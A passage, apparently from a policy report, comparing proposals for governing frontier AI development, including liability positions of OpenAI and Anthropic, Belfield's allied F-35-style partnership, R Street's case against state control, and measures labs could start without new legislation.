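OpenAI and Anthropic both want outside audits and oppose blanket protection from liability, although OpenAI backed the Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state rules on the frontier risks it covers, while Amodei would leave states free to go further in most areas.

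### Central projects and the case against state control

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. One advantage would be a single set of limits for stopping development, with no domestic rival to undercut them. Fear of a foreign rival would remain and could tempt officials to accept more risk. A partly state-controlled lab could face both domestic and foreign competition, so an authority that covers every lab matters more than one attached to a single project.

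Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, similar to the program that built the F-35 fighter. Belfield ranks this option first for safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse, a purely national project first for security, and private development first for feasibility. These rankings are based on judgment rather than measurement, and Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 program became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

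The allies and companies would mostly have a right to be consulted, while Washington made the final decisions. Their ability to leave could restrain a reckless government early on, but less so after they had spent billions of dollars on shared data centers. Belfield also warns that secrecy can suppress debate, as it did during the Cold War, when exaggerated fears of a "missile gap" encouraged an arms race. Whistleblower protections and reviewers with security clearances would help with this problem too.

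R Street rejects government stakes and central control, and prefers broad taxes and general regulation. The US Steel case showed that its concern about political interference is well founded. R Street also worries that officials with influence over an AI company could pressure it to change what its models tell people. A log of requests to alter models would make such pressure harder to hide.

Refusing shares would not remove the government's power as a customer, however. R Street's trust in competition also does little to address commercial pressure. An opponent of state control could still support the log, the limits on contracts and the expiry dates, because they restrain officials without giving them a new veto. The technical authority is harder to reconcile with R Street's position.

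### What could start without a new law

Congress would have to create a technical authority with binding power, which may take years. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that Democrats would try to regulate AI but that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

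Labs could start several of the other measures themselves. They could log officials' requests and let the accord's independent board committees read the log, set up an outside panel for unclassified objections, and insist on finishing their tests before delivery. But a lab that was the only one demanding these terms might lose government work to a competitor, as Anthropic did when OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon.
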